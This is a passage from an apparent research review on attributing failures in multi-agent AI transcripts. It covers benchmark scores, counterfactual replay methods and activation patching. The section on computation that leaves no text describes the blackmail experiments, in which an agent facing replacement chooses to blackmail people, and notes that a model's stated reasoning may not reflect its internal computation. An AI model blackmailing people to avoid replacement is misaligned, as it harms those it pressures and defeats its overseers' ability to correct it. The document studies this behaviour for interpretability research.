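Other work tests whether a method can find the mistake in a failed run. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains transcripts from teams of agents, labeled with the agent and step responsible for the failure. This table shows how often different methods found the right step. The GPT-4o and random results are the ones Liu and colleagues quote for comparison with their own, and the Opus-5 results are from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

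| Method | Algorithm-generated examples | Hand-crafted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, reading step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Gradients from small models, weighted by the question | 23.8% | 15.5% |
| Opus-5, reading step by step | 42.4% | 25.9% |
| Opus-5 with adaptive influence graphs | 55.2% | 29.3% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from better language models. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus-5 accounts for about 27 of the 40 percentage points gained on the algorithm-generated examples, and 17 of the 21 on the hand-crafted ones.

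It is less clear what these scores measure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the position of the labelled step is a confound, and reports accuracy as the improvement over a guess based on position. It also cites arguments that a single label is often unsuitable because a failure can have several reasonable explanations. Having a model read a finished transcript and name a step also does not test whether changing that step would have prevented the failure.

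*Who&When Pro* (2026) replaces these judgements with experiments. It exactly replays the beginning of a successful run, inserts an error and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, *Who&When Pro* keeps only the cases in which the error turns success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. These labels are much better evidence than an annotator's opinion. However, the selection leaves out errors that the agent would recover from and failures that need two mistakes. The inserted errors may also differ from the agent's own, which matters if models respond differently to text they would not have written.

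*CausalFlow* (2026) starts from a failed run. A language model proposes several corrections to a step, and the software re-executes everything after that step. If any correction leads to success, the step counts as responsible. This is useful for repairing agents, but a correction at step 8 may succeed by making up for a mistake at step 3, so the step where a correction fixes the failure may not be the one that caused it.

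### Computation that leaves no text

All these methods treat parts of the transcript as possible causes of the action. Liu and colleagues say that their traces describe the visible history, not the model's internal computation. This distinction matters for the blackmail experiments, in which an agent learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. This is evidence that the written statements about self-preservation did not drive the decision. It is weaker evidence about the model's motives because, as the researchers note, internal representations may not match the text.

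An agent can also act without writing any reasoning. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports activation patching on two Qwen models whose reasoning sections were left empty. The researchers used pairs of transcripts that differed in one token (a word or part of a word) and measured how patching changed the probability of a command to move a particular file.

In the middle layers, much of the effect came through the activations at older parts of the transcript. The text there was the same in both transcripts except for the one changed token. As with the empty square h4 in the chess network, the difference was in what the model had computed at those positions, so scoring the words there would not reveal that difference. Attribution could still identify the changed token as the original cause, but not what the model had computed from it by the time it chose the command.
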